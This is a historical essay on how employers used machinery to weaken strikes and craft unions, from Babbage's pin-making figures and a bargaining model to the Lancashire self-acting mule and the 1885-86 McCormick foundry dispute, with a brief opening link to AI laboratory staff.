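# How employers have used automation against strikes and skilled workers, and what this suggests for AI lab staff

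## Why hard-to-replace skill gives workers leverage, and how a machine can reduce it

Employers usually buy a machine because it does a job better or more cheaply than people do. Sometimes they have also bought machines, paid inventors to build them, or kept them in reserve because their workers had organised and were hard to replace. The best-known cases run from the cotton mills of Lancashire in the 1820s to the London newspapers of the 1980s, and historians still disagree about how much the machines affected the outcomes. Researchers and engineers at AI laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, also have some influence over their employers because few other people can do their work. The laboratories are trying to automate that work.

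A strike is a collective refusal to work until the employer meets the workers' demands. In a lockout, the employer stops the work by refusing to let the workers in until they accept its terms. Workers have leverage, the ability to win concessions, when their refusal to work would cost the employer more than conceding would.

That cost depends largely on how soon someone else can do the job. A skilled trade takes years to learn, so an employer cannot quickly replace the people who know it. Naidu and Yuchtman (2016), in *Labor Market Institutions in the Gilded Age of American Economic History*, trace strikers' leverage in the late nineteenth century to their ability to keep out strikebreakers, the people employers could legally hire to do strikers' work. Skilled workers were scarce and expensive to replace, while unskilled workers, who were easy to replace, relied on pickets, social pressure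 and sometimes violence. Skilled workers could still need pickets. At the Homestead steelworks near Pittsburgh in 1892, the union had only about 750 of the 3,800 workers. It asked the rest to join the strike, then organised the strikers into three eight-hour watches to guard the plant.

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the economist Alfred Marshall gave four conditions under which a small group of workers could raise its pay sharply by withholding its labour. He used plasterers as his example. Builders must have no good substitute for them at a moderate price. Buyers must want houses badly enough to pay more for them. Plastering must be a small part of the cost of a house; if it is 4 per cent, a 50 per cent rise in plasterers' wages adds only 2 per cent to the total. And the other people involved, such as bricklayers, must be willing to accept less for a while when building slows, which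 leaves more money for the plasterers. Marshall thought substitution limited this power, because people could do without some of the plaster or builders could get the work done "tolerably well" by outsiders. By that standard, a machine can weaken the plasterers' position even if it plasters less well than they do.

### What craft unions controlled

A craft union represents workers in one skilled trade and often controls training and entry to the trade. *Between Craft and Class* (Haydu 1991) describes how far this control went among American machinists and their British counterparts, who called themselves engineers. Employers chose the apprentices, but custom and union rules usually limited them to one for every four or five journeymen, the fully trained men. An apprentice served four years and learned mostly from the journeymen, who taught him loyalty to the trade before he had learned much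 metalworking.

The unions also claimed that only their members, the craftsmen, had the right to run machine tools. In American shops of the 1860s, the men would all have walked out if the owner had put a labourer on one. Craftsmen also controlled the pace and method of work. They worked from rough drawings, decided the order of operations, ground their own tools and set the speed of the machine. Haydu writes that employers often disliked the pace but had no other way to get the work done.

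These rules protected wages in ordinary times and also made strikes harder to beat. The limit on apprentices reduced the number of trained outsiders. The rule on manning (who works a machine, and how many workers it has) stopped labourers from picking up the skill by watching and trying. When machinists walked out, the owner also lost most of the knowledge of how to do the job, because nobody had written it down.

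### Babbage's principle

Deskilling is the redesign of work so that people with less training can do it. The mathematician Charles Babbage gave the classic account of why it saves employers money in *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Adam Smith had attributed the gains from dividing labour to practice, time saved and the invention of tools, but Babbage thought Smith had missed the most important cause. If one person makes the whole article, that person must be skilled enough for the hardest step and strong enough for the heaviest, and the employer pays for that skill and strength all day. An employer who splits the work into steps can pay for exactly the skill and strength each step needs.

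Babbage calculated this for pin-making. Four men, four women and two children made a pound of pins in a little over seven and a half hours of labour. Their pay ranged from 4½ pence a day for the boy who helped make the heads to 72 pence for the man who tinned the pins. More than half the time went on fixing the heads, which women did for 15 pence a day. The labour for a pound of pins cost about 13 pence. If the tinner had done all the work at the same speed and at his own rate, it would have cost 46 pence. Babbage says this is three and three-quarter times as much, but the figures in his table give closer to three and a half.

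The employer gains more than the saving on wages. Babbage noted that many trades required apprenticeships of five or seven years, whereas a boy who learned a single step would be useful almost at once. More parents would then put their children to the work, the number of workers would grow, and wages would fall. An employer who can train workers in weeks can also replace them that quickly, which is why the political economist Harry Braverman later built a theory of deskilling on this principle.

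Babbage also applied this principle to mental work. After the Revolution, the French government commissioned an enormous set of mathematical tables, and Gaspard de Prony, who ran the project, divided the labour in the same way. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulae. Seven or eight competent calculators turned these into numbers and checked the results. Between sixty and eighty others only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. Babbage, who was designing a calculating engine, expected it to replace this whole group.

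Machine shops went through a similar change between about 1890 and the 1920s. Managers moved the planning of jobs from the shop floor to the office, bought machines that each performed one operation, and split the craftsman's job among specialists. At the Ford Motor Company, skilled mechanics fell from 28 per cent of the workforce in 1910 to 2.4 per cent in 1917, by Haydu's figures. In the member firms of the British engineering employers' federation, skilled workers fell from 60 per cent in 1914 to 34 per cent in 1928. The change required more supervision. Ford had one foreman for every 53 workers in 1914 and one for every 15 in 1917, because foremen had to supply the judgement that workers no longer brought to the job.

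### A machine that never runs

A machine can also lower wages while idle, because it can improve the employer's fallback, which is what the employer gets if the two sides reach no agreement. The better a side's fallback, the more that side can demand.

Suppose a workshop's output is worth 100. If talks fail, the workers can earn 20 elsewhere and the owner, with nobody to do the work, gets 0. An agreement is therefore worth 80 more than the two sides would get in total without one. If they split that gain equally, the workers get 60 (their 20 plus 40) and the owner gets 40.

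Now the owner buys a machine and could earn 40 by running it without these workers. The workers can still earn 20 elsewhere, so an agreement adds only 40 to the 60 that the two sides could earn separately. Each side gets half of that gain on top of what it could earn without the other, so wages fall to 40 and profit rises to 60.

| Owner's fallback | Gain from agreeing | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
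| 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The owner in this example never switches the machine on, because the workers produce more than it does. Running it permanently would earn 40, the same profit the owner made before buying it, so after the purchase price the owner would be worse off. As a bargaining tool, however, the machine is worth up to 20 in each period when the two sides negotiate. Even a machine that could earn only 20 would lower wages by 10. The owner has reason to replace the workers outright only when the machine can earn more than 80.

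The size of the wage cut depends on the assumed equal split. If the workers are strong enough to take three-quarters of the gain, the same machine cuts their wages by 30 instead of 20. By this reasoning, the threat is worth most to employers who face the strongest unions.

Modern wage data fit that prediction. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined a large American household survey with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation. The threat of automation lowered wages even where employers had not adopted the technology, and lowered them more in labour markets with more union members. It also reduced the extra pay for experience. Occupations that score high on such an index may have been declining for other reasons, so the result supports the mechanism without proving that employers made threats. Leduc and Liu (2024) include the threat in a model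 of the business cycle, where it limits wage growth during booms, when workers could otherwise ask for more. Byambasuren also models robots as an improvement in the firm's fallback, and uses German data to measure how much the threat of robots lets employers hold pay down.

A specialised machine also carries a risk for the owner, who cannot get back the money spent on it. If it still needs skilled workers to run it, they can stop it and demand a larger share, which economists call hold-up. Presidente finds that the link between labour-friendly institutions and automation is stronger in industries where firms must sink large sums into equipment with no other use, such as car manufacturing. An employer that has already made such an investment has a reason to automate further. Because of hold-up, the machine in the example earns its 40 only if it can run without the strikers.

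Real disputes don't follow this arithmetic exactly. If both sides knew the numbers, they would never have a strike, since a stoppage leaves them with 60 to share instead of 100. Strikes happen partly because one side misjudges the other. Naidu and Yuchtman also cite research showing that about 80 per cent of American strikes in the last two decades of the nineteenth century ended in clear victory or clear defeat, rather than a division of the gain. When strikes end this way, a machine may have more effect on which side wins than on the size of a settlement.

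### Three uses of a machine in a dispute

Employers have used machines against organised workers in three ways: by having a new machine invented because of a strike, by adopting an existing one to win a strike, and by keeping one as a threat.

The English gun trade produced an example of each of the first two before 1832. Around 1812, the men who forged skelps (the flat iron bars that smiths folded into musket barrels) struck at a large factory for higher pay. The superintendent cut a tapering groove into a pair of rollers so that they would press bar iron into skelps. It worked, and the forgers' skill lost its value. Some years later, the men who welded the barrels struck just as their employers had to deliver a large order by a fixed date. One of the contractors already held a patent for welding barrels with rollers, but few had used the method because hand welding was cheap and the process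 had faults. The strike led him to return to the method, and he improved it until he no longer needed the strikers. The better-known case of adoption is McCormick's in Chicago, which installed moulding machines after a strike in 1885.

A threat to use a machine leaves much less evidence than actually using it. An idle machine has no output to count, and the workers may settle before anyone mentions it. An owner who keeps a machine in reserve pays for protection against a strike, much like one who keeps a stockpile. One iron firm of the same period always kept six months' supply of coal above ground, worth about £10,000, in case its colliers struck. The firm treated the interest it lost on the coal as a kind of insurance premium.

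### Four questions to ask of each episode

Four questions help to check whether a machine introduced after a strike had much to do with the union's collapse.

1. Was breaking the union a documented motive? Letters, minutes and testimony from the time count for more than a union's accusation or an owner's later boast. Babbage's principle gives an employer reason enough to deskill a perfectly docile workforce. Haydu includes troublesome craftsmen among the causes of change in the machine shops but puts markets first: specialised machinery paid once firms could sell bicycles, sewing machines and cars in large numbers.

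2. Did the timing fit? A machine that an employer ordered before a dispute was probably not a response to it, and one that arrived years afterwards cannot have won it. Patent dates alone can mislead. The roller-welding patent was older than the welders' strike, yet it was the strike that brought the method into use.

3. Did the machine do the work? Some machines turned out poor goods, or needed the same skilled people to run them. A poor machine can still lower wages, as the example shows, but only if it runs without the strikers and they believe that the owner would use it.

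4. What else defeated the workers? A crew of strikebreakers worth 40 to the owner cuts wages exactly as much as a machine worth 40, so the settlement alone cannot show which of them did it. Isaac, McKane and Jacobs (2022), in *Pitting the Working Class against Itself*, studied more than 4,500 American strikes between 1881 and 1886 and found that the employer's use of strikebreakers predicted the outcome better than anything else they measured. How the city policed strikes changed the size of the effect. Employers may have hired strikebreakers most readily where the strike was already weak, which would exaggerate the figure. The state often took a side as well. Naidu and Yuchtman report that 33 of the 112 occasions on which American states called out their militias between 1877 and 1892 were to put down labour unrest, more than for any other purpose. Judges issued a growing number of injunctions,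 court orders that could end a strike or clear away the pickets who were keeping strikebreakers out.

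## The self-acting mule and the Lancashire cotton spinners, 1824 to the late nineteenth century

Nineteenth-century writers treated the self-acting mule as the standard example of a machine invented because of a strike. Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer, designed it in 1825 after mill owners whose spinners were on strike asked him for help. But seventy years later, the men who ran these machines had one of the strongest unions in Britain.

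### What a hand-mule spinner did

Samuel Crompton built the first spinning mule in 1779. The mule had a long wheeled carriage that carried hundreds of spindles and moved about five feet out and back, several times a minute. On the way out, rollers fed loose strands of cotton to the spindles, which stretched and twisted them into yarn. By the 1820s a steam engine or waterwheel did most of the work on the outward run.

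The rest took skill. At the end of the outward run, a few coils of yarn remained around the tip of each spindle. In a step called backing off, the spinner turned the spindles backwards just far enough to free these coils. He lowered a wire across all the threads, then pushed the carriage home and wound on the new yarn. He turned the spindles with one hand and moved the wire with the other, so that the yarn built up into a firm, tapered package called a cop. He was winding hundreds of threads at once, and the right speed kept changing because each cop grew fatter as it filled and was narrower at its tip. If he wound too fast the threads snapped, and if too slowly they went slack and tangled.

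Most spinners ran two mules that faced each other, pushing one carriage in while the engine drew the other out. Piecers, usually children, rejoined broken threads, and a younger child swept up the waste. The job also took strength. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (2024), a study of one manufacturer's records from 1788 to 1792, concludes that strength was the main reason spinning changed from women's work to men's. The larger mules were heavy to work, but they spun the finest yarn most easily and earned the highest piece rates.

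The spinners held a choke point, a step in production where a few workers can stop everything that depends on it. The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles wrote in *Richard Roberts* that the rest of the mill depended on them. They were the best paid and the quickest to strike, and they often chose times when trade was brisk. When they left, the piecers and cleaners had no work either. In the early 1830s a hand-mule spinner earned 35 to 40 shillings a week, while a man at a power loom could earn about 15.

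### How the owners came to Roberts

Parliament legalised unions in 1824. Before that, the authorities could jail strike leaders. *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) describes how they ended a large wave of textile strikes this way in 1818-19. Francis Place, the main architect of legalisation, thought that only oppression held the unions together and that they would soon fall apart without it. Instead, strikes surged. Employers protested, and in 1825 Parliament restricted unions again, banning picketing but leaving the unions themselves legal.

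The spinners' strike came in the middle of this. Smiles writes that it gave the owners the idea of driving the whole mule by machinery, so that they would depend less on "the more refractory class of their workmen". Several mechanics told a Mr Ashton of Stalybridge that it was impossible. Ashton and two other leading spinning masters then called on Roberts, who told them he knew nothing about cotton spinning. They went back a second time and got no further. On a third visit they appealed to his business partner, Thomas Sharp. Roberts had been thinking about the problem since the first visit, and he now agreed to try. He produced a machine after four months' work.

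Roberts kept the mule's rollers and spindles but replaced the headstock, the part that drives the mule, with one that did the backing off and the winding on. A Manchester newspaper of November 1825, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Richard Roberts*, described a trial on a mule of 120 spindles. The mule often ran for half an hour without breaking a thread on the inward run, and it kept the tension the same whether a spindle was bare or held a full cop. The reporter thought it already spun as well as any hand-spinner and might in time spin finer yarn than anyone had spun by hand.

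The reporter was too hopeful, as the 1825 machine failed commercially. Roberts patented a better one in 1830 (Smiles gives the date as 1832). Its main addition was a pivoting arm that controlled the winding, with a chain linking the spindle drive to a nut on the arm. The further out the nut sat, the fewer turns the spindles made as the carriage ran in, so moving the nut outwards compensated for the growing thickness of the cop.

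### Ure and Marx on the same evidence

Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who toured the mills and admired them, described the strike in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), placing it in Hyde, Stalybridge and nearby towns. The owners, he wrote, feared losing their trade to France, Belgium and the United States, and promised Roberts generous support if he would invent a machine to free them from the spinners. Ure thought news of the machine had dismayed the spinners so much that it beat their union almost before the machine existed. He concluded more generally that when capital uses science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility".

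Marx quoted that sentence and others like it in *Capital Volume One* (1867). He accepted Ure's account of the machine's purpose but condemned that purpose. Marx thought one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 only to give capital weapons against workers' revolts, and he put the self-acting mule at the head of them. He also cited testimony from James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who had brought in self-acting machine tools after the engineers' strikes of 1851. Nasmyth said he had cut his adult male workforce from 1,500 to 750 and made considerably more profit.

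Marx also noticed that Ure had contradicted himself. Ure warned workers that their strikes sped up the development of the machinery that replaced them. A few pages earlier he had written that the factory system would have developed even faster without such conflicts.

The agreement between the two men adds little to the evidence, since Marx got his account of the mule from Ure. Ure had heard much of it from mill owners, and he wanted to persuade workers not to strike. Smiles is more useful on motive, because he wrote while Roberts was still alive and his details of Roberts's early life suggest that he had heard them from Roberts himself. An obituary of Roberts, reprinted by Grace's Guide, also traces the machine to "the formidable strikes among the hand-mule spinners". None of these accounts is a letter or a minute from 1824, but they agree that strikes led to the machine, and Smiles had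 no obvious reason to invent three visits and two refusals.

Still, Smiles liked this kind of story. He also says that Roberts designed a machine in 1848 to punch rivet holes for the Conway tubular bridge because combinations among the workmen were holding up the contractors. Linda Hall Library's *Richard Roberts* (2025) gives a plainer reason, which is that the holes the men punched did not line up. Smiles mentions the inaccuracy too, but puts the unruly workmen first.

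Saving money could also have been reason enough to want the self-acting mule. At one Stockport mill that Ure visited, six youths, each paid 14 shillings a week, and two boys ran three pairs of self-actors. The two youths on each pair cost 28 shillings a week, less than one hand-mule spinner. Babbage described this saving, and inventors had sought it for years. William Strutt of Derby and William Kelly of New Lanark had built self-acting mules that never came into general use, and Maurice de Jongh of Warrington patented another on the same day that Roberts patented his.

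The strike explains the timing of the effort best. Aurich and Dittmar find no rise in spinners' wages before the invention, so a sudden rise in the price of labour cannot account for it. They also quote Wheeler, who wrote in 1836 that ingenious men had been working on mechanical spinning for twenty-four years, and had worked hardest when manufacturers faced a strike or the threat of one.

### Calico printing and wool combing

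Tine Bruland, in *Industrial Conflict as a Source of Technical Innovation* (1982), discussed the mule alongside two other textile inventions, in calico printing and wool combing. She argued that industrial conflict had drawn inventors' attention to particular tasks, and that changes in wages and prices alone could not explain these inventions. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg had already suggested that the nuisance of strikes might have mattered more to employers than wage levels. Bruland meant her cases to show this happening in particular trades.

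The evidence of motive is much weaker for the other two. For calico printing, the printing of patterns on cotton cloth, a leading source is again Ure. The journeymen printers had a strong craft union, and Ure complained that they dictated the number and quality of apprentices, their own hours and their wages. The owners, he wrote, then looked to science for "deliverance from this intolerable bondage" and got machines that printed four or five colours at once, on cloth running through at about a mile an hour. He doesn't name a strike, a date or an inventor. Printing from engraved cylinders went back to the 1780s, so the conflict did not give owners the method, though it may have affected how fast they improved and adopted it.

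Edward Tufnell, a factory commissioner and a harsh critic of unions, wrote in 1834 that a strike the year before "was the cause of the invention of the wool-combing machine", and that the machine had completely replaced the strikers, who had been the chief ringleaders. But Edmund Cartwright had patented a combing machine around 1790, and thousands of men around Bradford still combed wool by hand in the 1840s. Tufnell may have been describing a real response by particular employers, but he was wrong about the trade as a whole.

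A fourth example in Ure's book has better timing than either. He saw placards all over Manchester advertising for yarn dressers, the well-paid men who prepared yarn for the power looms, and guessed that the existing dressers had gone on strike. Soon afterwards he visited an engineer's workshop and saw a new machine under construction that would let other workers do the dressing three times as fast. He later watched it running. He inferred the link between the placards and the machine himself.

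### Adoption before 1840

Even Roberts's improved mule spread slowly. In December 1834, nine years after the first patent, it was at work in just over sixty mills, with between 300,000 and 400,000 spindles, about 4 per cent of Britain's roughly nine million cotton spindles. It spun yarn of between 16 and 40 hanks to the pound (a hank is 840 yards), which was good enough for calicoes and velvets. The fine spinners of Manchester made much thinner yarn, and owners in that branch kept their hand mules well into the second half of the century.

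Grace's Guide puts the machine's development costs at £12,000 and the profits recovered by 1839 at only £7,000. Sharp, Roberts and Co. successfully cited this shortfall as grounds for extending the patent. The firm therefore had a reason to understate its profits, but the figure fits with what Ure wrote about the number of mills. It also means that the machine maker carried much of the risk. Any mill owner could warn his spinners about the self-actor without having spent anything on it.

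Some of the owners who did adopt it had other reasons. In December 1836 the *Preston Chronicle* reported that local masters were thinking of converting some of their mules. The paper understood that they mainly wanted to employ adults, such as hand-weavers, as piecers and attendants, because the recent Factory Act had restricted children's work. Preston's spinners were on strike that winter, and the strike may have been a second motive, which the masters did not give to the newspaper.

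### Longer mules and the unemployed spinner

In fine spinning, a bigger hand mule did more damage to the union in these years than any other machine. Ure says that nobody could enter the Manchester fine spinners' trade without the union's permission. The masters could not cut wages as fast as yarn prices were falling, so they lengthened the mules. A spinner on a longer mule earned more, which the union could hardly object to, but he also did the work of one or two other spinners.

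Friedrich Engels wrote in *Single Branches of Industry*, a chapter of his 1845 book on the English working class, that one spinner with a couple of children had formerly run 600 spindles but now ran between 1,400 and 2,000, which put two adult spinners out of work.

Ure was sure that the owners would have waited much longer to lengthen their mules if the union had been less demanding. Lengthening a mule was expensive, and the longer machines had to stand along the room instead of across it, which put the yarn in worse light. An owner who accepted these drawbacks could "get rid of indifferent or restive spinners". But longer mules also saved labour, so his accepting the drawbacks does not by itself prove that he wanted more discipline.

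Lengthening the mules weakened the spinners' leverage by leaving trained spinners out of work. By Ure's account, many of them refused power-loom work and lived on union funds, while the owners had plenty of good hands to choose from and could replace anyone who was careless. The longer mules still needed skilled men, but owners could now look for strikebreakers among the unemployed spinners. Supporting them also used up money the union would need for its next strike.

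The order of events counts against Ure's claim that the self-actor had defeated the spinners' union while it was still new. From 1825 to 1828 a slump held the unions back, and the only version of Roberts's machine was the one that had failed. After trade recovered in 1829, the spinners' leader John Doherty organised a Grand General Union of spinners across the kingdom. It broke up in 1831 after losing a long strike around Ashton and Stalybridge. Fear of the machine may have hurt the union's morale, but Roberts had patented the improved mule only in 1830, so few owners could have used it to replace the strikers.

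The law gave the owners some help by keeping picketing illegal, which made it harder for strikers to keep strikebreakers out. Employers could also prosecute workers for breach of contract under the Master and Servant Act of 1823, although Aurich and Dittmar note that employers in the textile districts made little use of it. On this evidence, unemployed spinners, the trade cycle and the ban on picketing did more than the self-actor to defeat the unions of the 1820s and early 1830s.

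### Why the minders survived

Ure expected the self-actor to get rid of most of the men and leave the work to adolescents and children. The machine eventually spread, first through the coarse and medium mills and later into fine spinning, but in Lancashire a grown man usually ran it. This man, now called a minder, had charge of a pair of mules and two assistants, a big piecer and a little piecer, much as the hand-spinner had.

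Growth protected some of the spinners. In 1835 Ure thought the "docile" ones had all found places in newly built mills, and the industry kept expanding for decades. The United Kingdom had about nine million spindles in the early 1830s, and Marx's figures from the factory inspectors show 28 million in 1857 and 32 million in 1868. Owners who were opening new mills had less reason to fight over who should run the mules.

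The minders also built a more durable union than the hand-spinners had. Employers still had to bargain with them, even though the self-acting mule was famous as a means of breaking strikes. The minders formed the Amalgamated Association of Operative Cotton Spinners in 1870 and negotiated detailed lists of piece rates with the employers. In November 1892 the employers demanded a 5 per cent cut in wages and locked the men out. The lockout lasted twenty weeks and ended in the Brooklands Agreement, which cut wages by a little under 3 per cent and set up a procedure for settling later disputes.

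William Lazonick's *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979) argues that the self-actor removed much of the spinners' technical skill, but they kept their position because the old way of managing labour still suited employers. Each spinner recruited his piecers, taught them and kept them working. The mill paid him by the amount of yarn, and he paid the piecers a fixed wage out of his earnings, so he gained directly when they worked harder. An owner who replaced him with youths or women would have had to hire overseers to manage the piecers. Lancashire also had many competing firms, so an owner who took on the union alone would have lost orders to the others during the dispute.

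Mary Freifeld disputed the part about skill in a 1986 article. She argued that the self-actor was never fully automatic and that the minder still did technical work that the quality of the yarn depended on. For example, on the early machines the minder had to move the nut along Roberts's pivoting arm himself as each new set of cops began to build up. If he misjudged this, the threads broke or the cops came out soft. He also had to adjust the mule for changes in the cotton, the weather and the thickness of the yarn. In her view, women had largely lost their place in mule spinning during the hand-mule years, and with it the chance to learn the skills from other women, which is why they did not take over the job.

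Both arguments have to account for Scotland, where some owners put women in charge of self-actors. These women could learn whatever skill the machine still needed, so skill alone is unlikely to have kept the job for men in Lancashire. But Lazonick's explanation also depends on the minder's skill, because a man could hardly train his piecers and keep up the output of a pair of mules if he could not set the machines properly.

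By the end of the century, the minder's skill was not especially scarce either. The big piecer had worked beside him for years and could usually do his job. There were many more piecers than vacancies, and some waited into their late twenties or beyond for their own pair of mules. In principle, every mill could have used its piecers to replace striking minders. The minders dealt with this by enrolling piecers in subordinate sections of their union, and a piecer who hoped to become a minder had good reason not to take a striking minder's place.

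## The McCormick foundry in Chicago, 1885-1889

In 1885, within months of losing a strike in its iron foundry, the McCormick reaper company in Chicago bought moulding machines driven by compressed air. The machines worked badly, but by the summer of 1886 the moulders' union had no hold on the factory. The self-acting mule, by contrast, worked well, yet the men who ran it still had a strong union. Writers on technology have since made the McCormick foundry the standard example of a company buying machinery to get rid of a union.

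### Why 84 moulders could stop the factory

McCormick's built reapers, horse-drawn machines for cutting grain, out of wood and iron. It cast the iron parts in its own foundry. *Extracción de trabajo y cambio técnico* (Toharia, 1984), a study based on the company's records, explains how the moulders made these parts.

A moulder started with a pattern, a wooden or iron model of the part in two matching halves. He set one half in a box and rammed a mixture of sand and clay around it. Then he lifted the pattern out, repaired any damage to the hollow it left, and made the other half of the mould in the same way. He put one box on top of the other and poured molten iron in through a channel. When the iron had cooled, the casting still needed cleaning and filing.

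Ramming the sand and lifting the pattern out of the mould took the most skill. Sand rammed too loosely gave way under the iron, and sand rammed too hard trapped gas and spoiled the casting. A careless moulder could also tear the mould as he lifted the pattern out.

Every reaper needed castings, so a stoppage in the foundry could stop reaper production. Only 84 of the factory's roughly 1,600 workers were moulders in 1885, according to a strike committee member whom Albert Parsons interviewed for his anarchist newspaper *The Alarm* (*Victory in the McCormick's Strike*, 1885). The moulders averaged about $18 a week at piece rates, while labourers in the same foundry earned $1.25 a day.

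Most of the moulders belonged to the national moulders' union, a craft union that struck McCormick's six times between 1862 and 1866. Leander McCormick, who ran the factory, wrote to his brother Cyrus in 1867 that the union completely controlled their foundry. One of the union's most important rules allowed each moulder only one helper. Like the machinists' limits on apprentices, this restricted how many outsiders could learn the trade.

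The McCormicks had trained as blacksmiths and left the foundry largely alone. In 1880 a new superintendent from New England reorganised the rest of the factory on the model of the gun makers, with gauges, templates and much more piecework, but he didn't touch the foundry. Even so, output more than doubled in the early 1880s without any serious shortage of castings, so the company had no obvious production problem for a moulding machine to solve.

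### The strike of spring 1885

Cyrus McCormick Jr. became president in 1884, when his father died. That December, after a year of record output and profits, he cut wages by 10 per cent for workers paid by the day and 15 per cent for those paid by the piece, including the moulders. Workers heard that he wanted the money for a $400,000 gift to a theological seminary, but Toharia found nothing to support this in McCormick's letters to his mother. The strike committee member told Parsons that the company had promised to restore the old rates on 1 March. When it did not, the moulders walked out in late March.

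The company brought 21 strikebreakers up the river by tugboat at night, then housed, fed and armed them inside the factory. It also hired guards from Pinkerton's, a private detective agency. On 7 April the other workers joined the strike, after the moulders agreed not to settle without them. The guards fired into crowds of strikers on the next two days and badly wounded at least one man. Strikers seized and burned a bus carrying rifles and revolvers. On 10 April railway switchmen refused to move the factory's freight, and the next day the company gave in.

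Parsons's account may be slanted, because he wanted his readers to conclude that arms had won the strike. The solidarity of the other workers probably mattered at least as much, because the company could not have built reapers with 21 strikebreakers in the foundry and nobody in the other shops. Output fell 11 per cent that season, and profits fell by half.

### Buying the machines

In March 1885 the company wrote to the Pneumatic Company of Indianapolis about its moulding machines. It asked what they cost, how long a shop would take to set up, and whether running the machines required experienced men. It explained that it was having trouble with some of its moulders.

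The company must have written this letter during the strike or just before it, not shortly after it as Toharia says, because the moulders walked out only in late March and the company held out until 11 April. It was therefore looking for a way to do without the moulders before it knew that they would win. Within about a month its managers had seen the machines and agreed to buy them for the next production season, which started in September.

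The company's interest in machine moulding may have begun before the strike. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *International Molding Machine Company*, a catalogue entry for a photograph taken in 1940, dates the start of Henry Pridmore's work on moulding machines for McCormick's to 1884. The entry doesn't cite a document, and the date could be company tradition. The company's quarrel with the moulders had already begun by 1881, when McCormick noted in his diary that the company had warned them about the "suicidal" course they were on.

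The company spent about $70,000 on the machines between September 1885 and March 1886. Toharia thinks this was probably its largest outlay on machinery up to then.

The moulders did not expect the machines to work. Their union journal reported in March 1886 that farm-machinery makers from the United States and Canada had watched a trial of one in Indianapolis the previous August, and that all of them judged it a failure except McCormick's superintendent and foreman. Both were moulders by trade, and the journal argued that they must have known better. It concluded that the company was using the machines as a pretext to clear union men out of every department. The union had an interest in saying so, but its doubts about the machine turned out to be justified.

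The factory closed each August between seasons, so the company could also avoid rehiring unwanted moulders when work resumed in September. Spectre's *What Happened at Harvester?* (2026), an essay that draws on several histories of the company, describes McCormick firing the troublesome moulders as he brought in machines that common labourers could guide.

When the machines proved disappointing, the company turned to what moulders called the buck system, in which one moulder concentrated on the difficult steps while several helpers did the simpler ones. This applied Babbage's principle without any machinery. It also broke the union's rule and gave more labourers a chance to learn the trade.

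### The lockout and the shooting of 3 May 1886

During the winter the moulders persuaded most of the factory to join the Knights of Labor, a national organisation open to unskilled as well as skilled workers. In February 1886 a committee asked McCormick to raise wages, dismiss five non-union moulders and replace them with men the company had laid off. The moulders' representatives also objected to the extra helpers.

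McCormick granted the wage increase at once. He said he would not force any moulder to take several helpers, but he insisted on dealing with each man individually and on hiring anyone he liked, union or non-union. Octane Press' *The Haymarket Affair* quotes him as saying that this right to hire "is something I will not surrender". A year earlier he had risked a strike to save on wages, but now he was willing to pay more if he could control hiring and the organisation of the work.

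The workers voted to strike, but McCormick locked them out first. Two weeks later he reopened with workers willing to cross the picket line, and this time the Chicago police protected them.

The lockout was still going on when a national strike for the eight-hour day began on 1 May. About 40,000 workers in Chicago joined it. On the afternoon of 3 May the anarchist editor August Spies was speaking to striking lumber workers near the factory when its bell rang for the end of the shift. Part of the crowd ran to the gates, attacked the strikebreakers as they left, and broke the factory's windows. Police arrived and eventually fired on the crowd. Around 200 officers then walked the strikebreakers home. The next morning's *Chicago Herald*, reproduced by Eastern Illinois University, reported that at least five strikers had been shot, two fatally. Although the paper was hostile to the strikers, it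 said the police had fired first, over the crowd's heads. Of the later accounts, Spectre gives at least one death, and the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Haymarket Square Rally* gives two.

A few hours before the shooting, the company adopted the eight-hour day and told the men inside that they could leave at half past two, according to the New York Times of 4 May.

Anarchists called a protest meeting for the following evening at Haymarket Square. As it was ending, police marched up to the speakers, and someone threw a bomb at the officers. Seven of them died, and the police shot into the crowd. A jury later convicted eight anarchists of murder, although the prosecution did not show that any of them had thrown the bomb, and the state hanged four, including Spies and Parsons. Police and employers used the panic to break up unions across the city. The McCormick strike collapsed, and soon after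 the verdict the company went back to a ten-hour day.

### Ozanne's account and Winner's essay

The labour historian Robert Ozanne reconstructed the episode from company records in *A Century of Labor-Management Relations at McCormick and International Harvester* (1967). He put the cost of the machines at $500,000. In his account, the unskilled workers who ran them made worse castings than the moulders had, at a higher cost, and the company abandoned the machines after about three years, by which time the union was gone.

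The story reached a much wider audience through *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay in which the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argued that the design or arrangement of a machine or structure can settle a dispute about power. Winner gave McCormick's a single paragraph, after a passage on the parkway bridges of Long Island. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses had built the bridges too low for buses in order to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from a public beach.

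Winner cited the McCormick foundry as evidence against the assumption that firms adopt new technology because it is more efficient. If the machines cost half a million dollars and made bad castings at a high cost, efficiency could not explain the purchase. Winner argued that McCormick bought them to "weed out the bad element among the men", by which McCormick meant the moulders who had organised the union. He concluded that the machines had served this purpose by the time the company scrapped them.

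Winner thought machinery could also have political effects without such a plan. His other main industrial example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which by the late 1970s had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in California and driven most small growers out of tomato growing. He knew of nobody who thought its inventors had intended this, so he needed McCormick's as a case where the intention was plain.

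### What the company's records show

The evidence of motive is unusually good. The phrase about the "bad element" could refer to dismissals alone, but the March 1885 letter connects the machines directly to the dispute. In it, the company told a manufacturer that it had trouble with its moulders and asked whether the manufacturer's machine could run without experienced men. The evidence on Roberts's mule includes no such letter.

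Toharia also quotes an 1894 letter in which the factory's superintendent, H. B. Utley, explained the company's spending on special machinery to Nettie McCormick, the founder's widow and main shareholder. Utley wrote that the machinery let the company use less skilled labour and made it more independent of labour every year. He cited this independence rather than lower costs, even though he had to justify the expense during a depression. The letter concerns machines from the 1890s, mostly for carpentry and metalworking, but it shows that managers still saw machinery as a way to depend less on workers.

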